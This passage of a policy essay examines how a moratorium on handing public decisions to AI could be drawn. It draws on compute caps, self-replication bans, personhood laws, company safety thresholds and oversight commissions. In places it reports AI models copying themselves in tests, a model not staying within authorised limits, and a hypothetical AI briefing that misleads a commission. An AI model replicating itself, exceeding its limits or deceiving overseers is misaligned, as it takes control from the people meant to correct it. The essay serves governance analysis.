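Cooperation broke down between ranges of 10 and 20, as the theory predicted. The results in the first and last rows match those of 2012 so closely that they probably come from the same sessions, so the two papers do not independently confirm each other. But Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2015), in *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, also found that every group succeeded with a known threshold and that uncertainty generally did harm.

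Better science might narrow the range of possible thresholds before the real one is crossed. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested whether this would help. Over ten rounds, 240 people in groups of six each decided how much of their $40 to contribute. Some groups knew that they needed $120 in total. The others knew only that the figure lay between $0 and $240, and after five rounds some of these received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range. Ninety per cent of the groups with full knowledge gave at least $120, compared with 30 per cent of the uncertain groups that received no warning. The share was 40 per cent among groups warned that the figure lay between $84 and $156, and 70 per cent among those given the narrower range of $108 to $132.

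With only ten groups of each kind, the difference between 30 and 70 per cent could be due to chance, though the precise warning clearly increased what people gave in the later rounds. Only two of the ten groups that received it reached the safe amount of $132, although this required just $22 from each player. The ten groups gave about $124 on average, which left roughly a one-in-three chance of disaster.

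A range of 60 to 100 transfers is wide, and governments under a moratorium would be tempted, as the players were, to leave the restraint to others. But the temptation depends on how much each party stands to lose. In the game with the widest range, if the possible loss had been €95 instead of €15, it would have been in each player's interest to cooperate as long as the others did. A government that believed it might lose power for good would have far more at stake. Governments may not believe it, however, and one that underestimates the loss a hundredfold will act on that estimate.

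Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that fear of an uncertain threshold is not enough and that a treaty needs its own penalties. They cite the Montreal Protocol, which protected the ozone layer partly by restricting trade with countries that stayed outside it. In their game, when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, a player who held back one expensive chip from a group that was about to buy 200 came out €0.80 ahead. A fine of €1 for each missing chip would remove that advantage, and nobody would have to know where the real threshold was. A bright line can replace an unknown threshold with a known one in the same way, if crossing the line itself brings a penalty. But a treaty would need a count of transfers as reliable as the laboratory computer's count of chips before it could fine anyone for crossing the line.

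## Lines proposed for AI and how existing ones have held

Most of the lines proposed for AI so far limit what developers may build, and a few limit the legal status an AI system may have. None counts transfers of public decisions to AI. The people who proposed these lines mostly wanted to prevent a catastrophe, so it would be unfair to fault the lines for handling succession badly. But anyone drafting a succession moratorium would probably borrow from them, and would need to know whether inspectors can check a line before anyone crosses it, how closely crossing it corresponds to a loss of human control, whether someone could get past it in small steps, and what it forbids or allows by mistake.

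### Caps on computing power

The most detailed proposal comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want a coalition led by the United States and China to stop anyone from building AI that is much smarter than humans at everything, until it is safe to do so. Their main limits concern FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while training a model:

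- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations.
- A developer who wants to use between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations needs approval and must accept monitoring.
- Nobody may keep more than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, or their equivalent outside a monitored facility. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

A cap on training is easier to check beforehand than any other line in this section. The most advanced models need thousands of specialised chips, which come from a small number of suppliers, and developers know roughly how many operations a training run will take before they start it. Inspectors who know where the chips are can therefore stop a forbidden run early.

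They would have more trouble with small clusters. Suppose each H100 performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, about half its top speed at low precision. Sixteen unmonitored chips would then pass 10²² operations in about a week and 10²⁴ in about two years. A hundred such groups could together reach 10²⁴ in a week, though working over the internet would slow them down. The training would be illegal, but each group's stock of chips would be within the limit.

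Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous abilities, so they set the cap low, for the same reason that favours a cautious limit on transfers. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. The cap would therefore forbid new models trained with as much computation as some that anyone can already download.

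The cap would also become looser every year. Researchers keep finding more efficient training methods, and on past trends the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. If that continued, the agreement would have to tighten its limits as follows just to stay where it started:

| Years after signing | Operations needed for what 10²⁴ achieves at signing | Chip limit needed for an equally strict check |
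|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 16 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 0.2 |

By the third year, inspectors would have to track individual chips, and eventually monitor home computers. To avoid this, Scher and colleagues also propose banning research into better training methods. They add that progress can come in jumps. The transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, saved about two years of ordinary progress.

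The research ban is much less of a bright line than the cap it protects, because someone has to decide whether a particular piece of mathematics "advances toward artificial superintelligence". A list of approved training methods would make this easier for the medium-sized runs that inspectors attend. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden research, so interviews and whistleblowers might catch much of it. Still, the 10²⁴ cap would stay meaningful only as long as officials applied the vaguer research ban well.

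The cap would probably delay a trust-handoff, because nobody could build much stronger systems. It would do little about a decision-handoff, because governments and companies could keep using the models they already had. A country could complete all 100 transfers in the handover series with AI trained before the treaty. Eisenpress argues in *Gradual AI Disempowerment* (2024) that AI might make a better chief executive or politician than a human without being smarter overall, since it can copy itself and work without rest.

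The cap would also cover some harmless models, such as a very large one that only forecast the weather. Scher and colleagues want explicit exemptions for specialised uses such as self-driving cars. For each exemption, an official would have to decide whether the model was really specialised.

California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in 2025, already uses a compute threshold for a milder purpose. It places special duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the proposed cap. Setting that threshold too high would exempt some developers from paperwork. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by experts advising the state's governor, calls thresholds imperfect but often necessary. It recommends that officials be able to replace the measure itself as well as change the number. That is sensible for disclosure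 rules, but in a moratorium, whoever could replace the measure could also end the moratorium without saying so.

The Californian law also shows how slicing can get past a threshold for harm. It treats a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier comparison, which found that neither this law nor the European Union's AI Act has a mechanism for adding up related incidents that each fall below the threshold. Twenty related accidents that cost $60 million each would total $1.2 billion, but nobody would have to count them together. The comparison also found no duty to report near misses and no way to escalate a case on the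 grounds that the harm would be irreversible, although irreversibility is the feature that matters most to a moratorium.

### Bans on AI that copies or improves itself

*Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) reports that a group including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Geoffrey Hinton met in Beijing in March 2024 and called for red lines in AI development. The group's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), proposes that AI systems should be unable to copy or improve themselves, or to create new systems with similar or greater abilities, unless humans explicitly approve and help.

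Another of their lines forbids AI systems to "unduly" increase their power and influence. This addresses succession more directly than any rule about copying, but it is a standard rather than a bright line, because what counts as "unduly" is largely up to whoever applies it. If an AI system managed a port well and its owners then gave it three more, it would be unclear whether the system had crossed the line.

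Inspectors can test for copying in advance, on an isolated computer. *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line*, a December 2024 paper from Fudan University, reports such a test, in which two freely available models started a separate working copy of themselves in 50 and 90 per cent of trials. On a literal reading, developers had crossed the Beijing line within nine months. But the models were copying files on a machine that the researchers had prepared, and nobody lost control of anything. A line closer to the danger would forbid the ability to spread to other people's computers and keep running there unnoticed, though testing for that ability is harder and riskier.

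The line on self-improvement is easier to erode in small steps than the line on copying. Suppose an engineer reads every change that an AI system proposes to the training of its successor. A year later she reads one in ten, and the year after that she approves them all without reading any. Every change has still had explicit human approval. The requirement of human *assistance* is stricter, but the scientists did not specify how much assistance was enough.

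The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which campaigners launched in September 2025, urged governments to agree on "clear and verifiable" lines by the end of 2026. The call names no lines, which probably made it easier to sign, but the campaign has offered examples separately. According to *'Red Lines' call to regulate AI could complicate enterprise compliance*, these include a ban on deploying systems that can replicate or "significantly" improve themselves without human authorisation, and a ban on developing systems that people could not shut down at once if they lost control.

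The campaign's ban on self-replication concerns deployment, whereas the scientists in Beijing wanted no system to have the ability at all. If deployment means release to customers, a company could keep such a system in its own laboratory and use it to build the next one. The word "significantly" also brings back the sorites problem, since a developer could make many improvements that are each insignificant but add up to a significant one.

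The campaign partly answers these doubts by asking developers to prove in advance that their systems will not cross the lines (Fast Company South Africa, 2025). The Beijing signatories also put the burden of proof on developers. Unclear cases would then count against the developer, so vague wording would make the ban stricter rather than weaker. A regulator would still have to decide what counted as proof.

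None of these lines would stop people from handing decisions to AI systems that neither copied nor improved themselves. The World Economic Forum (2025) presents red lines on AI behaviour, including unauthorised self-replication, as a starting point rather than a complete list. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026), a follow-up by one of the organisations behind the Global Call, covers loss of control and the autonomous control of critical infrastructure. A ban on the latter would at least overlap with the handover series. It might keep humans in charge of the electricity grid, though not of tax policy or the courts.

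Governments are unlikely to meet the campaign's deadline. On 21 September 2026, 22 political leaders asked UN members to consider a new institution to bring governments together when AI systems crossed defined capability thresholds. The leaders did not define the thresholds, and the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). On 9 November, seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, signed a text in Paris promising to report known risks and plan ways of interrupting their models. The French presidency announced no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). On 24 November, five weeks before the deadline, the head of the UN called for safeguards within a year, according to the headline of Euronews' *UN chief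 urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

Schwab and colleagues examined 20 jurisdictions that host no leading AI developer, including the European Union, and found that only 22 per cent of the relevant provisions were in binding law. Prohibitions covered what someone does with an AI system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. Authorities would therefore usually have to wait for harm before acting, which would be too late to prevent an irreversible step.

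### What researchers think of red lines

In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked researchers about lines on self-improvement and, where relevant, about the Beijing statement. They invited 182 people and interviewed 25, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the other five came from industry and nonprofit organisations. Twenty of the 25 considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

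The researchers nevertheless disagreed about whether red lines were a good response, and even supporters saw problems, mainly with specifying them. One forecaster said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk that worries people. "No autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger fairly well, but nobody knows how to measure it. A test score is easy to measure, but a system might reach that score without being dangerous, or become dangerous in a way the test doesn't cover.

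A concrete line can also become impossible to measure. One researcher at an AI company suggested watching for when AI could complete tasks that take a person 40 hours, using measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR described its measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with the tasks it then had. Inspectors could not have enforced a 40-hour limit until someone had written harder tasks.

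Others worried about enforcement and timing. One thought it would be "a nightmare" to get people to verify that they were following the rules, and some expected enforcement to require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. Another feared that a line would hold back useful work if drawn too early and be useless if drawn too late. A researcher at an AI company predicted that AI might reach any threshold set for the near term without much happening, which would make the threshold look silly. The Fudan experiment arguably supports his prediction. It also suggests that governments may care less about the next line after seeing one crossed harmlessly, a danger he did not mention.

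A former company researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Whether that trade-off is worth making depends on the decision. Case-by-case judgement is useful for hospital rotas, but many people would prefer a red line for a transfer of control to AI that nobody can reverse.

Field and colleagues conclude that researchers were sceptical of red lines and preferred transparency, for example a duty to report how far AI had automated a company's research. That goes a little beyond their results, in which opinion on red lines was divided and five of the 25 interviewees clearly preferred transparency to fixed thresholds. Only 14 per cent of the people they invited took part, ten interviewees came through personal contacts and recommendations, and one author working alone developed the categories for the answers. They defined a red line as a limit that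 should trigger a big response, so an interviewee who rejected red lines might still accept a plain prohibition.

The claim that concrete lines track the risk less well is therefore an informed opinion that nobody has measured. It fits the Beijing statement, where the line on power is closer to succession than the line on copying but much harder to apply. The claim probably doesn't always hold, though. Drafters can bring a precise rule closer to its purpose by adding detail, as Kaplow recommends, and a line can be both concrete and accurate if it covers only one route to succession.

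### Laws that deny AI legal personhood

A legal person can own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Three American states have passed laws to keep AI out of that category. Idaho's 2022 law denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment. North Dakota excluded much the same things from its legal definition of a person in 2023. In 2024 Utah barred its public bodies from granting or recognising personhood for a long list of things, including AI, plants, bodies of water and the weather.

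Ohio legislators introduced a broader bill in September 2025. It would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from owning property, marrying, or serving as directors or managers of companies. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the legislative session ends in December 2026.

These laws do well on the first question, because anyone can see whether a legislature has made AI systems legal persons, and can see it before the change takes effect. The ban also closely matches one route to succession, the legal one Adelstein recommends. The ban marks a difference in kind, like Schelling's "no gas", because an AI system cannot be partly a legal person.

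Legislatures can nevertheless grant programs the powers of a person one at a time, and they have started to. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999, under which two computer programs can form a binding contract even if no human knew about it or read the terms. The contract binds the people or firms that use the programs, so the programs have not become persons. But a state could later let programs hold money in trust, and then let them sue over a broken contract, without ever calling them persons.

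Companies offer another way to get around such lines. They are already legal persons, and the legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that American law may let someone set up a company, bind it by agreement to follow an AI system's decisions, and then leave it with no human members. The AI could then control the company's property without owning any itself. Ohio's ban on AI directors and managers would close part of this gap, unless the company appointed a human director who did whatever the AI advised.

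Such laws may also forbid too much. If a person had uploaded her mind to a computer, a court might classify her as AI and hold that Utah could not recognise her as a person. If AI systems turned out to have experiences, the laws would deny them the protection of legal personhood. States could still protect them from cruelty, as they protect animals without making them persons.

Nobody has yet put much pressure on these laws, so we can learn as little from their survival as from the first three decades of the 14-day limit on embryos. American courts have refused to recognise an AI system as an inventor or an author, but they did so by interpreting patent and copyright law and needed no special ban. Any of the three states could repeal its ban next year with an ordinary majority. A succession moratorium would need a firmer version of the same line before AI systems or their owners had much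 influence over elections.

### A ban that ends on a standard

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, published a one-sentence statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, as Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. The ban would last until most scientists agreed that superintelligence would be built safely and kept under control, and until the public strongly supported building it.

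*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) defines the superintelligence it would prohibit as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Nobody has a list of all cognitive tasks, so nobody can tell when AI has passed half of them. Even with a list, a developer could move from 40 to 45 to 49 per cent of the tasks, and would learn how well a model did only after training it. Unlike a cap on operations, this definition gives inspectors nothing to check before training.

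The signatories disagree about whether they asked for a ban. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, describes the proposal as a requirement for adequate safety measures and denies that it is a ban or "even a moratorium in the usual sense". Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, calls it an unequivocal call for a global ban. The Center for AI Safety, which reported more than 50,000 signatures, described it as a moratorium. The loose wording probably helped attract so many signatories, but they might well split when somebody first proposed lifting the prohibition.

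However, a vague condition for *ending* a ban is less dangerous than a vague description of what the ban forbids. A developer will probably carry on while people disagree about whether it has built something forbidden. Disagreement about whether to lift a ban leaves it in place, but only if the burden of proof lies with those who want to lift it.

The vagueness also does no harm at present, because neither condition is close to being met. In a poll that the institute released with the statement, 64 per cent of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds a notable lack of stable consensus among scientists even on how to manage the risks of today's most advanced systems. The vagueness would become a problem in a middle case, for example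 if 70 per cent of scientists and 55 per cent of the public were in favour, because the statement names nobody to decide whether that was enough.

A drafter could replace these conditions with numbers, such as requiring 90 per cent of researchers to agree in a survey and 60 per cent of voters to agree in a referendum. The referendum would be an improvement because a count of votes is easy to check, but the survey might not be, since AI companies employ a large share of the relevant researchers and could hire more. Both results would be weaker evidence if researchers and voters had come to rely on AI for advice.

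Scher and colleagues propose exact rules for training, but they too use a standard to decide when the agreement should end. They would consider lifting it once research on making AI safe had succeeded for years, experts agreed on methods that work for superintelligence, and strong controls against misuse existed. They leave the details open, which seems hard to avoid when nobody yet knows what the solution will look like.

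As a line against succession, the superintelligence statement is right to require the public's agreement as well as safety, and the compute cap leaves that agreement out. But both would let people hand over the government piece by piece to AI that was less than superintelligent.

### What companies did at their own thresholds

AI companies have drawn lines for themselves. Sixteen developers made commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and many have since published frameworks that name abilities that should trigger extra security or a pause. Jackson and colleagues object that most of these thresholds are qualitative. A typical one is whether a model would give "meaningful uplift" to someone trying to make a biological weapon. That identifies the right danger but is too imprecise to enforce consistently.

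Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do. It dropped that promise in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that under the new policy the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

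Anthropic therefore removed one of its own lines before it would have had to stop. There is a real argument for the change, since a company that stops alone may achieve little. Scher and colleagues estimate that even a pause by the whole United States alone might gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. But Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise. The difference by 2026 was how much it would have to give up by pausing, and the embryo guidelines were changed at a similarly awkward time. The new condition is also harder for outsiders to check, since they would have to judge whether a lead was significant.

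OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates dangerous abilities as "High" or, above that, "Critical". In the first version, from December 2023, OpenAI undertook to continue developing a model only if its risk, after safeguards, was High or lower. A revision in April 2025 required instead that safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk during the development of a Critical model. The events of 2026 then tested the threshold:

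- On 7 August OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" a Critical level of ability in cyberattacks for GPT-6 Astra, a model it had not yet released. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls, according to Reuters in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026).
- On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it named Astra its first model at the Critical level for cyberattacks.
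- On 3 September it began to release Astra to selected customers, in a version that refuses advanced requests of this kind. Only a small group of testers was to have the full abilities.

The threshold led OpenAI to slow its own work, tell the public and restrict what most customers could do. The threshold did not stop the model, and after the 2025 revision OpenAI had not promised that it would. It came in time to guide decisions about release, but would have come too late to limit what OpenAI built, because OpenAI learned only after Astra existed that it might be Critical, and took another 25 days to settle the rating.

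By contrast, in the same month OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI thus released a model that had reached its highest written threshold but held back a later one, apparently after judging the particular case. Two decisions by one company prove little, but they count against assuming that a written threshold is always the stricter safeguard.

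Astra's rating is also a problem for compute caps. Scher and colleagues warn that an agreement must come before anyone trains a system that could cause a catastrophe simply by running. After that, inspectors would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them, which would be far more intrusive. If OpenAI's own rating is right, a system that could cause a catastrophe through cyberattacks may already exist.

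They give the same warning about AI that can do much of the work of developing AI. In September 2026 Anthropic published one measure of this, the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from below 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August.

This is the kind of slide the handover series describes, but it happened in a single area and within six months. The share rose by an average of more than four percentage points a month. At that pace, an inspector who came once a year would find it about 50 points higher on each visit. The company did not have to cross the Beijing line to get there, since people still supervised the work and could say they had approved it.

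A treaty could limit this share to 25 per cent, for example, but the figure is less reliable than a count of operations. "Leads" is a matter of judgement, and Anthropic notes that it used its own models for the ratings. A small change in how the raters understood the word could move the company's figure from 26 per cent to 24. Independent raters would help if they applied one fixed definition every year and tested it on old examples.

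The share also doesn't measure whether people could take the work back, and neither does a count of transferred areas. An inspector could test this by asking staff to continue a few of the projects that Claude leads for a month without it.

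## Case-by-case judgement and designs that combine it with lines

When employees try to run a project for a month without AI, somebody has to decide whether they ran it well enough. A treaty can set the date and length of the trial in advance, but it can hardly settle that decision. Even a moratorium made mostly of bright lines would therefore need people to exercise judgement, and there is a good case for letting them judge more than the results of such trials.

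### What a commission can see

Drafters who set a limit of 40 transfers in 2026 could use only what people knew then. Ten years later, researchers might have a dependable way to check AI systems for hidden motives, and 60 transfers might be safe. Or AI systems might have become so persuasive that even ten would be too many. A commission could respond to either change within weeks, without waiting for the signatories to amend the treaty.

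A commission could also consider which areas a country had transferred, as well as how many. There are about 10²⁸ ways to choose 40 areas out of 100, and a limit of 40 would allow any of them. AI might run parks, museums and other services that nobody needs in an emergency, or its 40 areas might include dispatching the police, running the prisons and maintaining the identity register. Each of those three might be tolerable while people ran the other two, but an AI that held all three could identify, arrest and detain someone without any human taking part. Drafters would have to think of that combination in advance to forbid it, whereas a commission would only have to notice it when a ministry applied to transfer the third area.

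These advantages have to outweigh the commission's mistakes. Suppose that one of ten applications would end human control, at a loss of €1,000 billion, and that each of the other nine would bring a gain of €1 billion. A flat ban neither gains nor loses anything. A commission that approved all nine harmless applications would gain €9 billion, but if it wrongly approved the dangerous one with probability *e*, its expected loss would be *e* × €1,000 billion. It does better than the ban only if *e* is below 0.9 per cent, so it would have to catch more than 99 in 100 dangerous applications. If people could instead undo the bad transfer for €10 billion, the commission would do better than the ban for any *e* below 90 per cent, which almost any commission could manage. The same commission may therefore be accurate enough to judge reversible transfers but not irreversible ones.

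### Principles first, rules later

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed a staged approach to regulating the developers of the most advanced AI systems. Regulators would begin with broad principles, such as that systems must be "safe and secure", and would closely watch how developers applied them while building their own expertise. As good practices emerged, rules would gradually replace many of the principles.

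Schuett and colleagues mainly worry that early rules would lock in the wrong practice. Developers had mostly taught models to refuse harmful requests by training them on human feedback, but newer research suggested that intervening on a model's internal representations of harmful behaviour might work better. A rule that prescribed the older method would have given companies little reason to try the newer one. They think regulators already knew enough to list what information a developer must report, but not enough to specify which training data it must remove. California's Senate Bill 53, enacted the following year, resembles the first stage of their plan because it makes large developers publish a safety framework and follow it but leaves much of the content to them.

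Schuett and colleagues suggest that a developer might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough. This idea would suit a moratorium well. A ministry could submit evidence that people could take an area back from AI within two years. Schuett and colleagues think regulators are better at assessing such practices than at prescribing them in detail, and the same is probably true of a moratorium's commission. It could notice that a ministry's reserve staff had never worked without AI, even if it couldn't have written a complete list of what reserve staff need.

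The order of the stages is harder to borrow. Starting with principles makes sense if regulators can correct early mistakes. Schuett and colleagues also have severe risks in mind, so the difference is partly one of degree, but a country that mistakenly gave up its army might be unable to get it back. For transfers of that kind, a drafter should reverse the order, forbidding them outright at first and letting a commission make exceptions once people understand the danger better. Schuett and colleagues mention that American nuclear regulation moved in roughly that direction, from detailed rules towards principles. They also say that a more rule-heavy approach might be preferable if their assumptions are wrong. One assumption is that developers' incentives conflict with the public interest. They are unsure whether this favours rules or principles, since a company that can't be trusted to interpret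 a principle may also look for loopholes in a rule.

### Who appoints the commission, and who advises it

If each government appointed its own commission, ministries would apply to their former colleagues for approval. Foreign members would be more independent, though some might refuse a rival's application out of spite or trade approvals with each other. Many of the technical experts work for AI companies or hope to.

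A treaty could reduce the damage from bad appointments by requiring more votes for approval. Suppose the commission has nine members, and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of wrongly favouring a dangerous transfer. If five votes are enough, the commission approves about 2 per cent of dangerous applications. If it needs eight, it approves about one in 53,000. But requiring eight votes also blocks more harmless transfers. If each member recognises a harmless transfer 80 per cent of the time, the eight-vote commission approves 44 per cent of them, compared with 98 per cent for the five-vote commission. Supporters of a moratorium would accept those extra rejections for an army, but probably not for a hospital rota.

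The protection disappears if all nine members read the same briefing. Suppose an AI system writes the briefing, and in 5 per cent of dangerous cases it wrongly persuades every member that the transfer is safe. The commission will then approve at least 5 per cent of dangerous transfers, however many votes approval requires. A treaty could require some members to gather their own evidence without AI. They would be slow and might miss things that AI would have found, but their mistakes would be different from the other members'.

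Matthew Adelstein and Fin Moorhouse discussed a related difficulty on the podcast of Forethought, a research organisation where Adelstein was a visiting scholar. People may be unable to tell whether an AI system is better than any human at philosophy, because they can't evaluate work far above their own level. They considered training AI systems to reason in different ways and looking for conclusions the systems share, but Moorhouse doubted that AI systems could evaluate themselves as reliably as this plan requires. This is a good reason to keep the commission's question narrow. Its members can find out whether the planning office can still plan without knowing whether an AI's values are correct.

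Human judges may also be less competent than they think. *The Long (Self-)Correction* lists being bad at philosophy and long-range strategy among the flaws that make humans unready to build extremely powerful technologies, and adds that people don't realise how incompetent they are at both. Drafters share these flaws, but a drafter who knows she is probably overconfident can lower the limit once, before anyone has applied, while a commission has to correct for its overconfidence every time a plausible application arrives.

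More time might not help either. *the long reflection as the great stagnation* argues that a society that stopped growing in order to think could become worse at thinking. In war and commerce, people who misunderstood the world have suffered for it, and without that pressure ideas might spread because they were enjoyable to believe or helped some group claim resources. The essay's example is Japan, which produced no great intellectual advance that the author knows of during its centuries of near-isolation. One country is thin evidence, and a succession moratorium would not have to stop economic growth. The worry applies more to a commission than to a whole society, though, because a commission that refuses a transfer never finds out whether the transfer would have been safe. Regular drills in which officials work without AI would at least give the commission some results to check its judgement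 against.

### Whether the commission would be a lock-in of its own

A body strong enough to stop succession everywhere might be nearly as hard to remove as the AI systems it was guarding against. Hanson (2021) made this objection to the long reflection in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*. He argues that many small choices by different people tend to push in the same direction, and within a few decades add up to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. Because such changes are common, preventing them for centuries would take what amounts to a world government. People would get used to a static world and come to see it as ideal, and if ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could block that forever.

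William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* describes a "lock-in paradox", in which people must lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Hanson replies in his review, *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, that central powers able to enforce a long reflection, or to stop nations from competing, could themselves freeze values by dominating everyone. He thinks values would converge much faster under such regulators than under open competition, and that MacAskill doesn't consider this risk.

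Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, adds that people would first have to decide questions that the reflection was meant to settle. To remove the danger of nuclear war for good, for instance, they might need a global government, and whether to have one is such a question. He also thinks that only authoritarian institutions could stop states from breaking the agreement, because a state that doubts the others will keep it has a reason to break it first. Suppose that a completed reflection is worth 100 to each of 50 states, that breaking the agreement first is worth 40, and that a state which waits while another breaks it gets nothing. If each state has a 2 per cent chance of breaking the agreement, the chance that the other 49 all keep it is about 37 per cent. Waiting is then worth 37 on average and breaking the agreement 40, so every state has a reason to break it, and the true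 chance of each doing so is much higher than 2 per cent.

On these figures, a penalty worth 5 would be enough to keep the states in the moratorium, and imposing one that small would hardly require an authoritarian government. If breaking the moratorium first were worth 90, the penalty would have to exceed 53, and a state that expected to dominate the world with AI might not fear any penalty.

How far Hanson's objection applies to a succession moratorium depends on how succession would happen. He accepts that people could prevent a few exceptional dangers, such as nuclear war, with much weaker coordination than a long reflection would need. If succession required a few conspicuous transfers, such as those of the army, the courts and the vote, a commission could prevent it with about as much power as a nuclear inspectorate. If it happened through millions of small decisions in firms and households,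 as *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts, a commission able to stop it would have to be close to what Hanson fears. Supporters of a moratorium could reasonably give up on preventing the second kind of succession to avoid creating such a body, but they ought to say that they are doing so.

Hanson's review also contains a partial answer to his own objection. He points out that firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely and still change their values a great deal. A human commission would also change as members retired and new ones disagreed with them, while AI systems with fixed values might not. This answer is much weaker if the commission uses AI to enforce its rulings.

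*Liberalism Forever* (2026) would rely on markets and democracy instead. It argues that most of the standard reasons for both would still hold after advanced AI and the settlement of space, including the ability of democracies to correct errors and redistribute wealth peacefully. It also argues that the long reflection sounds liberal in the abstract but may turn illiberal in practice. A drafter who agreed could make the commission answerable to elected parliaments and let it refuse transfers but not order them. But Kulveit and colleagues doubt that elections would still correct errors once governments no longer needed their citizens' work, so a moratorium can't assume that democracy will repair a bad decision.

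### How courts count small steps together

Lawyers have long dealt with people who divide a large project into pieces. A 1985 European law required governments to assess projects likely to have significant effects on the environment before approving them. Ireland exempted peat extraction below 50 hectares, new forest below 70 and land reclamation below 100. The European Commission sued, and the European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Fifth Chamber)* (1999) ruled against Ireland on all three exemptions.

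The judges objected to thresholds based on size alone, because a small project can do serious or irreversible damage in a sensitive place. They also held that a government must stop developers from escaping assessment by splitting projects. Ireland admitted that no peat project had ever undergone an assessment, even though machines had greatly increased small-scale extraction. In the Burren, an area of limestone pavement rich in rare plants and ancient remains, a survey had found 59 newly cleared sites covering 256 hectares, an average of just over four each. Ireland replied that this was less than 1 per cent of the Burren. That is a fair point about the scale of the damage, but it is not an explanation of how the thresholds would have prevented more.

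Ireland's forestry rule contained a cumulative cap, but the cap applied to each applicant separately. It counted each new plantation together with any adjoining land that the same applicant had planted in the previous three years, so different developers could plant side by side without an assessment. The Pettigo Plateau, an almost untouched bog, covers about 2,097 hectares, so 30 developers with 70 hectares each could have planted all of it. A moratorium that let each ministry transfer five areas every three years would have the same fault, because 20 ministries could transfer all 100 areas in the first three years. The cap has to cover the whole country and count from a fixed date.

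At Clonfinane Bog in County Tipperary, a company began extracting peat in 1994 on less than 50 hectares, so it needed no assessment. When someone first asked in 1996 whether it needed one, the works already covered more than 50. A threshold works only if somebody measures regularly, not just when a developer applies. The judges did make prevention easier by letting the Commission win on the wording of the Irish rules, without waiting for proof of harm. Under a moratorium, other signatories could similarly challenge a national law full of loopholes before a ministry used any of them.

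The Commission claimed that intensive sheep grazing had degraded 60,000 hectares in the west of Ireland. The European Court of Justice accepted that sheep farming had grown without restraint, but the Commission lost on this point because it hadn't shown that sheep farming was a "project". Ireland had argued that it would be absurd to make a farmer seek consent every time he wanted more sheep. An official who relies on AI a little more each month is in the farmer's position, because she never starts anything that she could seek consent for. To catch this gradual change, inspectors would have to examine all 100 areas every year, including those that no ministry claims to have transferred.

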